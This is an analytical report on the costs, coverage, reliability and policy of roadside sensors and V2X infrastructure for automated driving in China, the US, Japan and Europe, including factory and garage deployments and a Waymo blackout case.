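Much of the appeal of roadside sensors was financial. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Fully Intelligent Transportation through Infrastructure-Vehicle Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, forecast that moving perception and planning to the roadside would cut the cost of a self-driving car by more than 50 per cent. Two of them worked at PerceptIn, a company developing such a system. In their own vehicles, sensing, perception and localisation accounted for more than 80 per cent of the computing power and hardware cost. They expected later cars to need only basic perception and controls.

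Robotaxis did get cheaper by about that much, but for other reasons. Baidu's sixth-generation model, the RT6, cost 200,000 yuan (about $27,700), 60 per cent less than its predecessor, according to Futu's *Baidu Apollo Launches 6th-gen Robotaxi With 60% Lower Cost* (2024). S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Baidu reduces Apollo RT6 production cost, advancing in autonomous vehicle market* gives 250,000 yuan for the same car. Futu's figures imply that the predecessor cost 500,000 yuan, so even by the higher figure the RT6 cost half as much, and it still carried its own sensors.

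This weakens the argument, because replacing onboard sensors saves less money when they are cheap. It does not refute the forecast, which was about a stripped-down car that no robotaxi company appears to have put into service. Carmakers can also save money by fitting fewer kinds of sensor. Tesla's driverless taxis in Miami, for example, rely on onboard cameras, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*.

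### Cars that already drive on outside sensors

At Stuttgart Airport, a driver can leave a car in a handover zone at garage P6 and start the parking service from an app. Stereo cameras in the garage find an empty space, watch the aisle and detect people or obstacles. Computers on site plan each manoeuvre and send it to the car, which can also drive the ramps between storeys. Bosch's *Driverless parking from Hamburg to Munich* says this keeps the technical requirements for the car to a minimum.

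Germany's motor transport authority approved the system, which Bosch developed with Mercedes-Benz, for commercial use at Level 4 in November 2022. According to *World first* (2022), by the garage's operator APCOA, the service was at first limited to that one garage and to certain versions of the Mercedes S-Class and EQS, luxury cars whose buyers have little need to save money on sensors. Bosch and APCOA planned to start equipping 15 more German garages in 2023 and eventually several hundred worldwide.

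BMW has taken the method further at its plant in Dingolfing, Bavaria, where new cars drive themselves for more than a kilometre, from two assembly halls through a short test course to the finishing area. According to the lidar maker Hesai, the drive starts when a car leaves the production line and the factory opens a secure connection to it. Fixed lidars along the route scan the surroundings, and software uses their data to build a live model of the yard, classify objects and locate the car. Planning software from the Swiss company Embotech calculates a path in real time and controls the steering, accelerator and brakes over a mobile link.

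The car receives commands and makes no driving decisions. BMW's project manager Sascha Andree calls the car "more or less blind" in MotorwayAmerica's *BMW pilot project*. According to BMW Group's *High tech in production*, one advantage is that the system works whatever options the customer has ordered, so a basic model can drive itself as well as an expensive one.

This takes a lot of equipment for a short route. The software at Dingolfing processes 60 million lidar points a second to guide about 300 cars a day, according to Auto Innovations' *Outsight’s Software Solution Powers Automation Across Automotive Factories*. That is equal to the output of 46 of the 128-beam lidars described earlier. PerceptIn's design for public roads had eight lidars per kilometre, two on each of four roadside units.

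BMW also uses the system in Leipzig. Lidar News' *Autonomous In Plant Navigation Relies on Lidar* reported plans to add Regensburg and Oxford in 2025, and Debrecen in Hungary once production began there. Outsight, which supplies the lidar software, says more than a million cars have moved automatically in BMW's factories. At 300 a day that would take nine years, so the total must include much busier routes or count some cars more than once. Either way, the system is in routine industrial use. In July 2026 Walford reported that Embotech had taken on a partner to install its Level 4 system, certified by the inspection company TÜV SÜD, at more factories, ports and distribution centres.

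#### When the link drops

A car that relies entirely on outside sensors has little choice but to brake if it loses its connection. Until it stops, its safety depends on the last data it received from them. The table shows how far the car travels before stopping if it takes half a second to register the loss and then brakes at 6 m/s². The last column shows how far someone walking at 5 km/h gets in that time. The speeds are illustrative.

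| Setting | Speed | Car travels | Pedestrian walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garage or factory yard | 10 km/h | 2 m | 1.3 m |
| City street | 50 km/h | 23 m | 3.9 m |
| Motorway | 120 km/h | 109 m | 8.4 m |

In a garage, the system can protect everyone by keeping a few metres around the car clear. That may not be enough on a city street, where a pedestrian who was on the pavement in the last image could be in the middle of the lane before the car stops.

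For public roads, Liu and colleagues proposed several layers of backup. If one roadside unit fails, the car uses data from the others. If the direct radio fails, it switches to the 5G network, and if both fail, it takes a safety measure such as stopping on the hard shoulder. But a car in the middle lane of a motorway has to cross another lane to get there, and without roadside data or its own sensors it could not check whether that lane is free. Their design does keep enough sensing on board to respond to immediate hazards, which they call reactive perception. The car must therefore carry enough sensing for the hardest manoeuvre in its fallback, even if the road normally supplies everything else.

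### Would it work on a city street or a motorway?

Cars can drive without their own sensors in garages and factory yards because speeds are low, external sensors cover the whole site, the site has a single owner, access is controlled, and a car can stop almost anywhere without danger. A public road can meet some of these conditions.

Normal driving speed is the hardest thing to reproduce with roadside sensors alone. A city could limit cars without their own sensors to 10 km/h, but few people would ride in them, and a car that slow would be a hazard on a motorway.

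Roadside sensors can cover a motorway more easily than a city. A motorway is long and open, so the same sensor layout could repeat every few hundred metres, although tall lorries would still block some views. City streets have parked vans, side roads and building entrances, and their blind spots change whenever someone parks. In the CarlaNCAP simulation, 12 cameras at one junction did not improve on the car's own sensors when the car turned across a cyclist's path.

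BMW owns the sensors and the yard, and it controls the cars until they leave for the customer. If a lidar goes out of alignment, BMW can halt traffic while someone fixes it. It can also test every model with the system before using it. The Stuttgart garage involves several companies, but they sought approval for only one building and a short list of cars. On a city street, dozens of carmakers would have to entrust their passengers to equipment that someone else maintains. A motorway may have a single operator, but its cars also come from many carmakers.

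Access is easier to control on motorways, because pedestrians and cyclists are banned, but there are still human drivers, debris and breakdowns. Public garages do have pedestrians, which is why Bosch's cameras detect people in the aisle, but the slow speed of the cars makes them much easier to protect. City streets are open to children, delivery riders and dogs.

Stopping as a precaution does little harm in a factory yard, where a stopped car delays only the cars behind it. On a city street it is usually tolerable, unless the car blocks a junction or an ambulance. On a fast road it can cause a crash. In March 2026, Baidu robotaxis halted in the main lanes of a Wuhan expressway, and other vehicles ran into the back of some of them, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

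A motorway therefore nearly meets the conditions for coverage and access but falls far short on speed and stopping. A city street partly meets the stopping condition and fails the others. Blind driving is most promising in places that resemble a yard, such as ports, depots and bus garages.

### Why partial coverage saves little hardware

Even if a city met all these conditions on most of its streets, a driverless car would still need sensors good enough for the worst street it might use, because it cannot add them mid-trip. If a share p of street sections has coverage and a trip uses n sections at random, the chance that the whole trip is covered is pⁿ. With 95 per cent of sections covered, a 20-section trip has a 36 per cent chance of full coverage (0.95²⁰). Even with 99 per cent covered, almost one such trip in five would include a gap. Real coverage comes in clusters, so a taxi that stayed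 in one well-equipped district would be more likely to have full coverage than this estimate suggests, while one that crossed the city might be less likely.

Chinese cities have gone further than most but are still a long way from 95 per cent. The Nanjing Municipal Government's three-year plan, *南京市“车路云一体化”建设三年规划*, lists 154 equipped junctions, of which 82 have full sensing. The city has 67 roadside lidars, fewer than one for each junction with full sensing.

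Beijing has equipped all 304 junctions in the 60 square kilometres of its demonstration zone, according to the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *车路云一体化路侧智能基础设施 第5部分*. But equipping every junction does not cover every street. If the junctions formed an even grid, they would be about 440 metres apart. Liu and colleagues report a range of 125 metres in each direction, which would leave about 190 metres uncovered in the middle of each block. In Wuhan, 3,379 km of road were open to self-driving cars by the end of 2023, according to Huang, Liu and Zhang's *武汉加速跃向全球“自动驾驶”第一城* (2024). At four units per kilometre, covering all of it would take about 13,500 units.

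A car with a few cheap, short-range sensors could drive slowly through gaps in roadside coverage. This would work on a short, quiet side street and save some hardware. It would not work on an uncovered main road, where a car at 15 km/h would obstruct other traffic, or at a junction where the car has to see fast traffic from a distance.

The Baidu–Tsinghua white paper argues that a self-driving car needs a second, equivalent set of equipment in case the first fails, and that roadside sensors could save money by serving as that backup for many cars at once. But a car that needs a backup on covered streets also needs one on uncovered streets, unless it can stop safely there with whatever still works. Roadside computers could do some of the car's computing where there is coverage, which would save electricity, but the car would still have to carry a computer for use elsewhere.

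Partial coverage can reduce the hardware a vehicle needs if the vehicle never leaves the covered area or if a person drives through the gaps. A shuttle on a fixed route between a station and a car park could do without most of its sensors if the whole route had coverage and the shuttle drove slowly enough to stop safely. On the white paper's C4 road, a car with driver assistance drives itself until the equipped stretch ends, and then the driver takes over. That might suit a private car on a motorway, but not a robotaxi, which has nobody on board to take over. The private car would still need to handle a lost connection until its driver took over.

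## What does the equipment cost, and why do so few cars use it?

A driverless car that uses roadside data still needs its own sensors, so equipping a junction adds to the total cost of automated driving. The expense may still be worthwhile because one set of roadside sensors can serve every passing car equipped to receive the data. The cost per car therefore depends heavily on how many cars have that equipment.

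### What a junction costs to equip

The most detailed prices come from China. *In Depth* (Liu, Qin and Ding, 2024), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, cites an employee of a company in the field who said the cameras, radars and computers for one junction can cost 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). Maintenance and software bring the total to more than 1 million yuan. Xiao (2024), in *China Is Working on Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration Plan*, quotes an analyst who said the hardware for a whole road costs 1 million to 2 million yuan per kilometre.

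Both sources are anonymous and the figures are two years old, so they are only a rough guide, but they are consistent with each other. PerceptIn's design for public roads had four roadside units per kilometre, which at 500,000 yuan each would cost 2 million yuan.

A radio without sensors costs much less. Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, won a $19.6 million federal grant to connect 750 roadside units with about 400 units in vehicles, according to RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan*. That averages about $17,000 per unit, roughly a quarter of the lower Chinese price for a junction with sensors. The average probably understates the price of a radio on a pole, because some of the 750 roadside units are "virtual", presumably software that sends the same messages over the mobile network.

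Onboard sensors now look cheap by comparison. The price of equipping one junction would buy two of Baidu's RT6 robotaxis, sensors included. At the RT6's lower reported price of about $27,700, each of its eight lidars must cost far less than $3,500, because that price also covers the rest of the car. A factory can fit identical sensors to thousands of cars without the on-site mounting, wiring and alignment that each roadside set needs.

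### Upkeep and replacement

Electricity is a minor expense. Sensors and a computer that draw 500 watts day and night would use about 4,400 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $660 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The data link can be cheap too, if the roadside computer sends only object lists. The 50-object list described earlier adds up to about 65 gigabytes a month, which a mobile connection can carry. Raw lidar data would need a fibre cable, which adds the cost of digging a trench.

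Labour costs are harder to cut. For *The Sensor Dilemma in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), Mir, Sandhu and colleagues tested radars, lidars and cameras at a junction in Colorado Springs for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. They had to align the lidars' measurements by hand, and they list automatic calibration, which would let a crew "hang it and go", as an unsolved problem. The lidars also detected objects over a shorter range than specified, and the researchers consider lidar's long-term reliability questionable.

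Wu Junxian, who runs Shanghai's vehicle-road-cloud data company, estimated that a medium-sized Chinese pilot costs tens of millions of yuan a year to maintain. He was one of ten operators and experts interviewed for *2025车路云一体化年终总结* (拾元, 2025), a year-end review on a Chinese traffic-industry site. If such a pilot had 400 junctions at 500,000 yuan each, construction would cost 200 million yuan. Annual upkeep of 20 million yuan, near the bottom of Wu's range, would be a tenth of that.

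Equipment can also become obsolete while it still works. The American connected-vehicle pilots used DSRC, a radio technology that the FCC is now shutting down. Cities that still have DSRC units at their junctions have to replace them or lose the service.

### The cost per car

Mir and colleagues point out that the United States has 300,000 junctions with traffic signals and 300 million vehicles. With a thousand vehicles for every junction, roadside sensors look cheap. Equipping all the junctions at $100,000 each, a price between the two Chinese figures, would cost $30 billion, or $100 per vehicle.

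But only vehicles that can receive the data benefit directly. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) puts the share of vehicles equipped for V2X in China at around 4 per cent in 2025. At the same share in the United States, 12 million vehicles could use the $30 billion network, or $2,500 per vehicle. The table uses an assumed yearly upkeep of a tenth of the construction cost.

| Penetration | Vehicles equipped | Construction cost per equipped vehicle | Upkeep per equipped vehicle per year |
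|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 million | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 4% | 12 million | $2,500 | $250 |
| 25% | 75 million | $400 | $40 |
| 100% | 300 million | $100 | $10 |

The 4 per cent figure for China probably refers to new cars, since carmakers offer the radio on fewer than 30 models. If so, the share among all cars on the road would be even lower. TechInsights forecasts about 25 per cent by 2030 if the government tightens its requirements, but it takes years to replace the cars already on the road. If the share of new cars with the radio rises steadily from 4 to 25 per cent between 2025 and 2030, and new cars replace a fifteenth of the fleet each year, only about 6 per cent of cars on the road would have it by the end of 2030.

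The $30 billion also excludes the radios in the cars and every road between the junctions. The analyst quoted by Xiao hoped the price might fall to 500,000 yuan per kilometre. Even at that price, equipping all of China's 5.4 million kilometres of road would cost 2.7 trillion yuan ($376 billion), about as much as the country has invested in high-speed rail. Equipping the 4 million miles of road in the United States at the same price would cost about $450 billion, 15 times as much as the junctions. Equipping only the Interstates and other freeways, roughly 67,000 miles, at the current Chinese price would cost about $15 billion to $30 billion.

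### Why carmakers and cities wait for each other

A carmaker that installs radios pays for one in every car, but its customers benefit only where roadside equipment transmits data. A city that equips a junction pays the full price even if only one in 25 passing cars can receive the data. Each side therefore has little reason to act while the other does little. Geddes acknowledged this problem in 1940.

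The shortage of cars with radios limits roadside sensors less than it limits car-to-car warnings. With radios in 4 per cent of cars, the chance that two cars on a collision course both have one is 0.04 × 0.04, or one in 625. A roadside sensor can detect a car or cyclist without a radio, so only the car receiving the warning needs one. But the junction must also have sensors. If a quarter of junctions did, only 1 per cent of all junction crossings would involve both a car with a radio and a junction with sensors.

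Chinese carmakers have been quick to adopt other driving technology. In 2026, 70.5 per cent of new passenger cars had Level 2 driver assistance, and 34.2 per cent had a version that can follow a navigation route, according to Xinhua's *工信部：深入推进“车路云一体化”生产准入和通行试点* (2026). Those features work on ordinary roads and carmakers control their quality, whereas using roadside data makes carmakers depend on equipment that a city bought and maintains.

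The head of automated driving at a large technology company told Liu, Qin and Ding that many carmakers fear greater liability, because no rules settle who is responsible if a self-driving car crashes while using a smart road. According to Yao Danya, a professor at Tsinghua University interviewed by 拾元, roadside detections are also not yet accurate or stable enough to control a car directly. The relevant Chinese standard requires positions accurate to within 0.5 metres and detection of at least 99 per cent of targets, but weather and poor installation make the results fluctuate. Momenta, a Chinese developer of self-driving software, regards roadside equipment as helpful but unnecessary, according to *'Vehicle-Road-Cloud' Integration Paves the Way for Autonomous Driving* (Liu and Qin, 2024).

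A city can avoid the deadlock by starting with vehicles it already controls. Maricopa County plans to put its 400 vehicle units in buses, emergency vehicles and freight fleets. Li Keqiang, a Tsinghua engineering professor and a leading advocate of the Chinese programme, says that roadside equipment made buses in Tianjin and Suzhou 30 per cent more efficient to operate and cut their power use by 10 per cent, though he has an interest in the programme's success. Buses are a sensible place to begin because they pass the same junctions all day and the city can equip both the buses and the route.

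### What China's 20-city pilot has achieved

China has tried to end the wait by building the roadside equipment first. In January 2024, five ministries launched a 2024–2026 pilot of vehicle-road-cloud integration, and in July they named 20 cities. 5GAA, an industry association that promotes mobile-network technology for cars, says in *V2X State of Play in China II* (2025) that the aim is to move from isolated sites to continuous city-wide coverage. The country already had 7 national pilot areas for connected vehicles, 17 demonstration areas and 16 smart-city pilots.

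It is unclear how much the cities have spent. By August 2024, they had announced plans worth more than 30 billion yuan, according to Liu and Qin. An industry estimate of investment by the end of that year was 20 times as high, at more than 600 billion yuan. That estimate probably describes the market suppliers hoped for, since Huaxin Securities, a Chinese brokerage, estimated the potential market for city roads, motorways and cloud platforms at a similar 567 billion yuan.

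TechInsights counts more than 11,000 roadside units nationwide. Xinhua reports over 60,000 sets of equipment of all kinds in the pilot cities, serving more than 100,000 vehicles. If both of Xinhua's figures are close to the true totals, each set serves fewer than two vehicles. The argument for sharing sensors assumed a thousand vehicles per junction. (The count of vehicles may be conservative, since Shanghai alone reports serving over 100,000.)

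Claims of full coverage may not mean continuous sensing. Yang Lei, the chairman of a company involved in Wuxi's pilot, told 拾元 that the city had covered 5,000 kilometres of road with 6,253 sets of equipment and connected more than 4,000 junctions with traffic lights. Continuous sensing at four units per kilometre would need 20,000 units, so most of Wuxi's coverage must consist of connected traffic lights and sensors at selected places.

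Yang reports that peak-hour capacity rose by 17 per cent and that congestion on the main routes ended 12 minutes sooner. He has a stake in the project, but the results are plausible, because a city that knows where its queues are can time its signals better. Better timing helps every driver, so a city can benefit before more cars have the radio. This is also a reason to judge part of the spending as traffic management, and compare it with ordinary traffic detectors, rather than treat it as a contribution to automated driving.

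Other projects have done worse. Some cities have paused theirs, according to 拾元, and Liu Jinjing, a director of the Shenzhen operator, said some equipment stood idle because officials built it without understanding what it was for. An employee of a semiconductor company told Liu, Qin and Ding that some projects saved money by using consumer-grade chips and switched the systems on only for official inspections. This is one person's account, but the temptation is obvious when a city gets credit for installing equipment and few cars would be affected if it were off.

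#### Cheaper equipment and paying customers

The programme has since moved towards matching equipment to the location. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in January that China had completed a draft standard that would create a single grading system for roadside equipment on city streets in all 20 cities. A city could then fit basic equipment at most junctions and full sensors where they are most useful. Nanjing already does something similar, with full sensing at only about half of its equipped junctions. The agency also reported that ten functions were ready for wide use, including traffic-signal information and cooperative emergency braking.

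Someone still has to pay for upkeep. Beijing has begun supplying signal and blind-spot data to self-driving companies such as Baidu, and red-light countdowns to carmakers such as Audi. Shanghai has signed commercial contracts with two companies. If 100,000 vehicles shared an upkeep bill of 20 million to 40 million yuan, the cost per vehicle would be 200 to 400 yuan a year ($28 to $56). Many drivers could afford that, but Wu says carmakers are reluctant to subscribe and too few motorists pay for such services. Liu Jianquan, who manages another Shanghai operator, suggests that cities provide basic services free and charge for extras. Signal data would suit the free service, because each additional user costs almost nothing to serve and a charge would keep the number of users low.

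Carmakers have become more involved during the pilot. In 2025, Beijing's demonstration zone, by then 600 square kilometres, tested two functions with 15 carmakers. In the first, cars used roadside data as well as their own sensors to brake for obstacles, and avoided every one. Without the number of runs and the result for the same cars using only their own sensors, this is weak evidence that the roadside data helped. The second function advised drivers what speed would get them to the next light while it was green, and raised the average number of junctions they passed without stopping by about 50 per cent.

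By October 2026, the group had grown to 22 carmakers, including BYD, Xiaomi and Toyota, with 21 models in joint tests (张, 2026, *“车路云一体化”产业链初成 比亚迪、小米、丰田等22家车企入局*). The partners planned to offer the first functions through apps and dashboard displays in 2026 and connect them to the cars' driving systems in 2027. So in these models, roadside data will mostly inform human drivers until after the pilot period ends.

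Liu Jinjing called 2026 the year of the "big exam", when the first pilot cities face their acceptance checks. That October, Li Keqiang reported progress in counts of companies, models and roads, with roadside equipment covering about 32,000 kilometres by July, or 0.6 per cent of China's road network. These counts show that supply is growing, but the case for expansion depends on whether the equipment prevents crashes or shortens journeys, and by how much. Cities began a new round of tenders in September without waiting for that evidence, according to Ziniu News' *车路云试点继续扩围* (2026), which named running costs as one of the main tests once projects move from pilots to normal operation.

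### The United States: targets without a mandate

U.S. policy lets carmakers and road agencies decide whether to install the equipment. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024) set national goals for V2X in three stages.

| Goal | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway System with V2X | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Signalised junctions with V2X in the 75 largest metropolitan areas | 25% | 50% | 85% |
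| All junctions in the country with V2X | no goal | 40% | 75% |
| Commitment from carmakers | 2 carmakers | 5 models | 6 carmakers, 20 models |

Under the plan's lopsided goals, public agencies would equip three-quarters of the country's junctions by 2036, while carmakers would need to offer only 20 compatible models. The plan included no legal requirement or dedicated money, and the department accepted that some carmakers might not see a business case. Fierce Network's *Will nationwide V2X gain traction in the U.S.?* quotes a consultant who wondered whether carmakers would take part at all.

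Connecticut Public (2024) reported that John Bozzella, head of the carmakers' main trade group, blamed "regulatory uncertainty" for the slow progress. He was partly right, because within a few years the government had changed both its choice of radio and the frequencies set aside for it. The communications regulator's later rules confirmed C-V2X and removed much of that uncertainty, but they did not increase the number of equipped junctions a carmaker could advertise to customers.

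Some projects have gone ahead. By August 2024, the department counted about $200 million in active grant projects that included V2X. 5GAA (2026) lists the first American "Day One Deployment District" among its members' achievements in 2025.

Larger sums depend on Congress. The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill, passed its House committee by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026. States could spend money from several large road programmes on digital infrastructure, according to the *Summary of Surface Transportation Reauthorization Legislation* (2026) by ITS America, the trade association for transport technology. The summary lists no requirement for carmakers to install V2X and no fund reserved for it, so roadside units would compete with resurfacing and guard rails for the same money.

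ATTAIN, a grant programme for transport technology, would continue at $60 million a year, and no recipient could get more than a tenth of that. At $100,000 a junction, the largest possible grant would equip 60 junctions. If the programme spent its entire five-year budget on junctions, it would equip 3,000, or 1 per cent of those with signals. In a letter to the committee, ITS America (2026) welcomed the bill but asked for "greater directed investment in technology".

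The bill would also forbid spending federal transport money on lidar from "foreign countries of concern". That would presumably exclude the Chinese companies Hesai and RoboSense, leaving American cities with fewer suppliers. The ban would probably raise the cost of equipping a junction.

The House had still not voted in late June, when NACo (2026), the association of American counties, joined a call for a vote. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) expected Congress to work on a long-term bill in 2027, after the November elections, with many new members on the responsible House committee. Davis works for a campaign group that puts road repair first and wants to discard the current bill, while the committee's likely next leader would rather build on it. Either way, the 2028 target date for the first set of national goals will probably be close by the time any new long-term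 money arrives.

### Japan and Europe

Japan has decades of experience with roadside warnings but is only now writing national standards for sending such data to self-driving cars. Its transport ministry set up a headquarters for automated driving in January 2026 and announced seven measures in June. DIGITAL X's *自動運転×道路に関する国土交通省の取り組み【第2回】* (2026), written by an official in the ministry's road bureau, describes them. One includes the standards for roadside equipment, and another includes a trial on the Tohoku Expressway, where roadside equipment will help automated lorries merge and send them information about the road ahead.

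A motorway merge is a good place for a roadside unit. In simulations by Bae, Kang and colleagues, a unit helped far more there than in an average scene. An operator can equip a few merges without covering the whole road, and freight companies run the same lorries along the same route, so a small number of radios would get a lot of use.

Europe has too few equipped roads to make full use of its equipped cars, even though only two million cars have ITS-G5, less than 1 per cent of the roughly 250 million in the European Union. These cars can exchange warnings with one another as well as with roadside units, so their owners get some benefit without any public spending.

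The choice of radio remains a problem. In Paris in 2025, members of 5GAA demonstrated a system that protects pedestrians and cyclists in real traffic using a direct form of 5G, which existing cars with ITS-G5 cannot receive. TechInsights (2026) finds that European policy favours continuity with existing systems, while India favours cheaper equipment based on mobile networks, and that these differences slow large-scale adoption. A carmaker that sells the same model in several regions may need a different radio for each, which gives it more reason to fit none.

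Safety ratings could give carmakers a reason to fit V2X radios before many roads transmit, without a mandate. Euro NCAP's star ratings help sell cars, so carmakers would benefit from points for V2X. 5GAA lists the Chinese equivalent, C-NCAP, among the bodies working on C-V2X standards. However, the points would have to reward a measured safety benefit, or carmakers would fit radios to pass the test with little benefit to drivers.

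### When roadside equipment is worth the money

A public agency with a fixed budget could put sensors beside the road or help pay for connections between cars. Ahmadian Shahreza's master's thesis at York University in Toronto, *Investment and Financing of Roadway Digital Infrastructure for Automated Driving* (2024), uses a mathematical model to compare the two. In the model, roadside sensors are the better investment when traffic is light, because few cars are close enough to share what they detect. As traffic grows, connecting the cars becomes the better investment, because their combined sensors cover more of the road. In very heavy traffic, roadside sensors are sometimes better again.

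The model measures travel time in a single lane used only by connected automated cars, with no unexpected objects. It therefore leaves out hidden pedestrians, who are the best reason to install roadside sensors, and the deadlock, because it assumes every car already has a radio. With only 4 per cent of cars equipped, those cars are rarely close together even on a busy road, so the model's result for light traffic, that sensors do more good than car-to-car radio, probably applies almost everywhere for now. But the model takes the budget as given, and a quiet road may have too few cars to justify spending on either.

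#### Could tolls pay for it?

Ahmadian Shahreza also asked whether tolls could cover the cost. For ordinary roads, economists have a neat result known as the self-financing theorem. Suppose V cars an hour use a road of capacity K, and each trip costs its driver c(V/K) in time, which rises as the road fills. An extra driver delays all the others, and the ideal toll charges for that delay:

toll = V × c′(V/K) / K

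where c′ is the rate at which the cost of a trip rises as the road fills. Total revenue is V times the toll, or V²c′/K. A sensible planner widens the road until one more unit of capacity costs as much as the delay it saves, which is V²c′/K². If each unit of capacity costs p, then p = V²c′/K². Multiplying both sides by K gives

pK = V²c′/K

The left side is the cost of the road and the right side is the toll revenue, so the road pays for itself.

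In the thesis, the theorem fails for a new road built with roadside sensors, because the ideal toll does not raise enough to cover both the road and the sensors. A likely reason is that a sensor, unlike a lane, costs about the same whether ten cars or a thousand pass it. Tolls can cover the cost of adding sensors to an existing road, but only if the road is busy enough relative to its capacity. They can pay for a new road with sensors if the planner counts the crashes that the sensors prevent, but no one has yet measured that safety benefit for driverless cars.

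#### The price of preventing a crash

A rough calculation can show how large that benefit would have to be. Suppose the $30 billion network lasts ten years and upkeep costs $3 billion a year. The network would then cost $20 per vehicle per year if every vehicle were equipped, or $500 per equipped vehicle if only 4 per cent were. Suppose also that each vehicle covers 11,000 miles a year and that the data prevents one in ten injury crashes at intersections or with pedestrians and cyclists. The crash rates in the table come from Waymo's comparison of its own cars with human drivers.

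| Who drives the equipped vehicles | Cost per crash prevented, all vehicles equipped | Cost per crash prevented, 4% equipped |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | $9,000 | $220,000 |
| Driverless cars as safe as Waymo's | $160,000 | $4 million |

For comparison, the U.S. Department of Transportation cites an estimate that two types of car-to-car warning could prevent 439,000 to 615,000 crashes a year and save $55 billion to $74 billion, or $120,000 to $125,000 per crash. By this standard, the network would be an excellent investment if it warned every human driver, but a doubtful one if only 4 per cent of vehicles had the equipment. For driverless cars, it would roughly break even once all vehicles had the equipment and would be hard to justify before then.

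Doubling the one-in-ten assumption would halve every figure in the table. Injury crashes cost more than the average crash, which favours the network, but many of the crashes happen away from signalised junctions, where the network would have no sensors. None of these adjustments would close the gap with driverless cars at 4 per cent, where the cost is more than 30 times the saving.

A city can prevent more crashes per dollar by equipping only its most dangerous junctions. If the worst 5 per cent of signalised junctions had a quarter of the preventable crashes, equipping only those would cost $1.5 billion and prevent five times as many crashes per dollar as equipping them all. The Japanese operators began with their most dangerous bends for the same reason.

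#### Starting with data the city already has

Declared data, such as signal timings and lane closures, doesn't require roadside sensors. The city has to connect its signal controllers, keep the lane maps accurate and publish the data in a standard format. Even at Maricopa's average of $17,000 per unit, connecting all 300,000 signalised junctions would cost about $5 billion, a sixth of what it would cost with sensors. The cost should be lower for the many city signals that are already linked to a control centre.

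The mobile network also removes much of the deadlock. A software update can let a car with a data connection receive signal timings and road closures, which is how the Chinese carmakers plan to introduce their first functions. ITS America promoted direct radio for years, but its page *V2X & Connected Transportation* now lists a plan for deploying V2X outside the reserved frequencies. If a carmaker can add the service without new hardware, it is worth doing even when only one city is connected.

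The main benefit of signal timing data is fewer stops, and on its own it will not reveal a pedestrian behind a van. The safety case for road closure data is stronger, because it might have kept some of Waymo's cars out of the freeway construction zones they entered in 2026. Publishing closure data for a whole fleet could cost less than equipping a single junction.

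## What happens when shared infrastructure fails?

A single feed of road closures can serve a whole fleet, so it costs little per car, but one fault can cut it off for every car at once. Whether cars can rely on data from the road therefore depends more on what else fails with the supply, and what the cars do next, than on how often the supply fails.

### When a second source helps

Suppose a car can learn the colour of a traffic light from its own camera or from a radio message, and each source works 99.9 per cent of the time. Each source is then out for about 8.8 hours a year. How long the car goes without service depends on its planner's rule for using the two sources.

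If the car needs both sources to cross, it loses service whenever either is out. The chance that both work is 0.999 × 0.999, or 99.8 per cent, which leaves about 17.5 hours a year without service, twice the downtime with one source. If either source is enough, the car loses service only when both are out together. If failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is about 32 seconds a year.

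Failures are often not independent. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly separate systems, or many cars, at once. Low sun can blind the camera without affecting the radio, but a blackout darkens the lamps that the camera reads and also silences the radio, unless the radio has a battery. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that a fixed share β of each source's failures strikes both. If u is the share of time each source is out, the share of time without either is

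βu + ((1 − β)u)²

The first term covers failures with a common cause, and the second covers independent failures that happen to coincide. If 5 per cent of failures have a common cause, the car is without service for about 27 minutes a year, roughly 50 times as long as if all failures were independent.

| Arrangement | Time without service per year |
|---|---|
| One source | 8.8 hours |
| Two sources, car needs both | 17.5 hours |
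| Two sources, either is enough, independent failures | 32 seconds |
| Two sources, either is enough, 5% of failures shared | 27 minutes |
| Three sources, any is enough, 5% of failures shared by all | 26 minutes |

Shared faults account for 26.5 of the 27 minutes, so adding a third source with the same weakness barely helps. Halving the number of shared faults nearly halves the total.

These figures cover only the time when a source gives no reading. A source can also be wrong, and then letting the car cross when either source reads green is more dangerous than requiring both to agree. Suppose each source independently mistakes a red light for green once in 10,000 times. The car will run about two red lights in 10,000 if either source is enough, but only one in 100 million if both must read green. A sensible planner combines the two rules by relying on one source when the other gives no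 reading and stopping when they disagree.

### One car or a thousand

Availability percentages also don't show how many cars stop at once. In a fleet of 1,000 cars whose onboard sensors each work 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently, one car is out of action on average, and the chance that ten or more are out at any given moment is about one in nine million. If all 1,000 cars instead depend on one shared service that also works 99.9 per cent of the time, the average is still one car, but the whole fleet is stuck for about 8.8 hours a year. Ten recovery crews that each needed half an hour per car would take 50 hours to move them all, so most cars would stay where they were until the service came back.

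Onboard perception has shared faults too, because the cars in a fleet normally run the same software. Waymo's school-bus violations, for example, came from a single software release. A roadside source from another supplier is unlikely to contain the same bug, which is a good reason to have one as a backup. But losing a service that every car needs stops them all, while the Waymo bug affected cars only around school buses.

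### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. Sometimes the car first requests confirmation from a remote worker. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout caused a spike in these requests. A backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

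Such a queue can grow quickly. In a hypothetical case, 20 workers who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 40 requests a minute. If a blackout raises demand from 10 requests a minute to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes.

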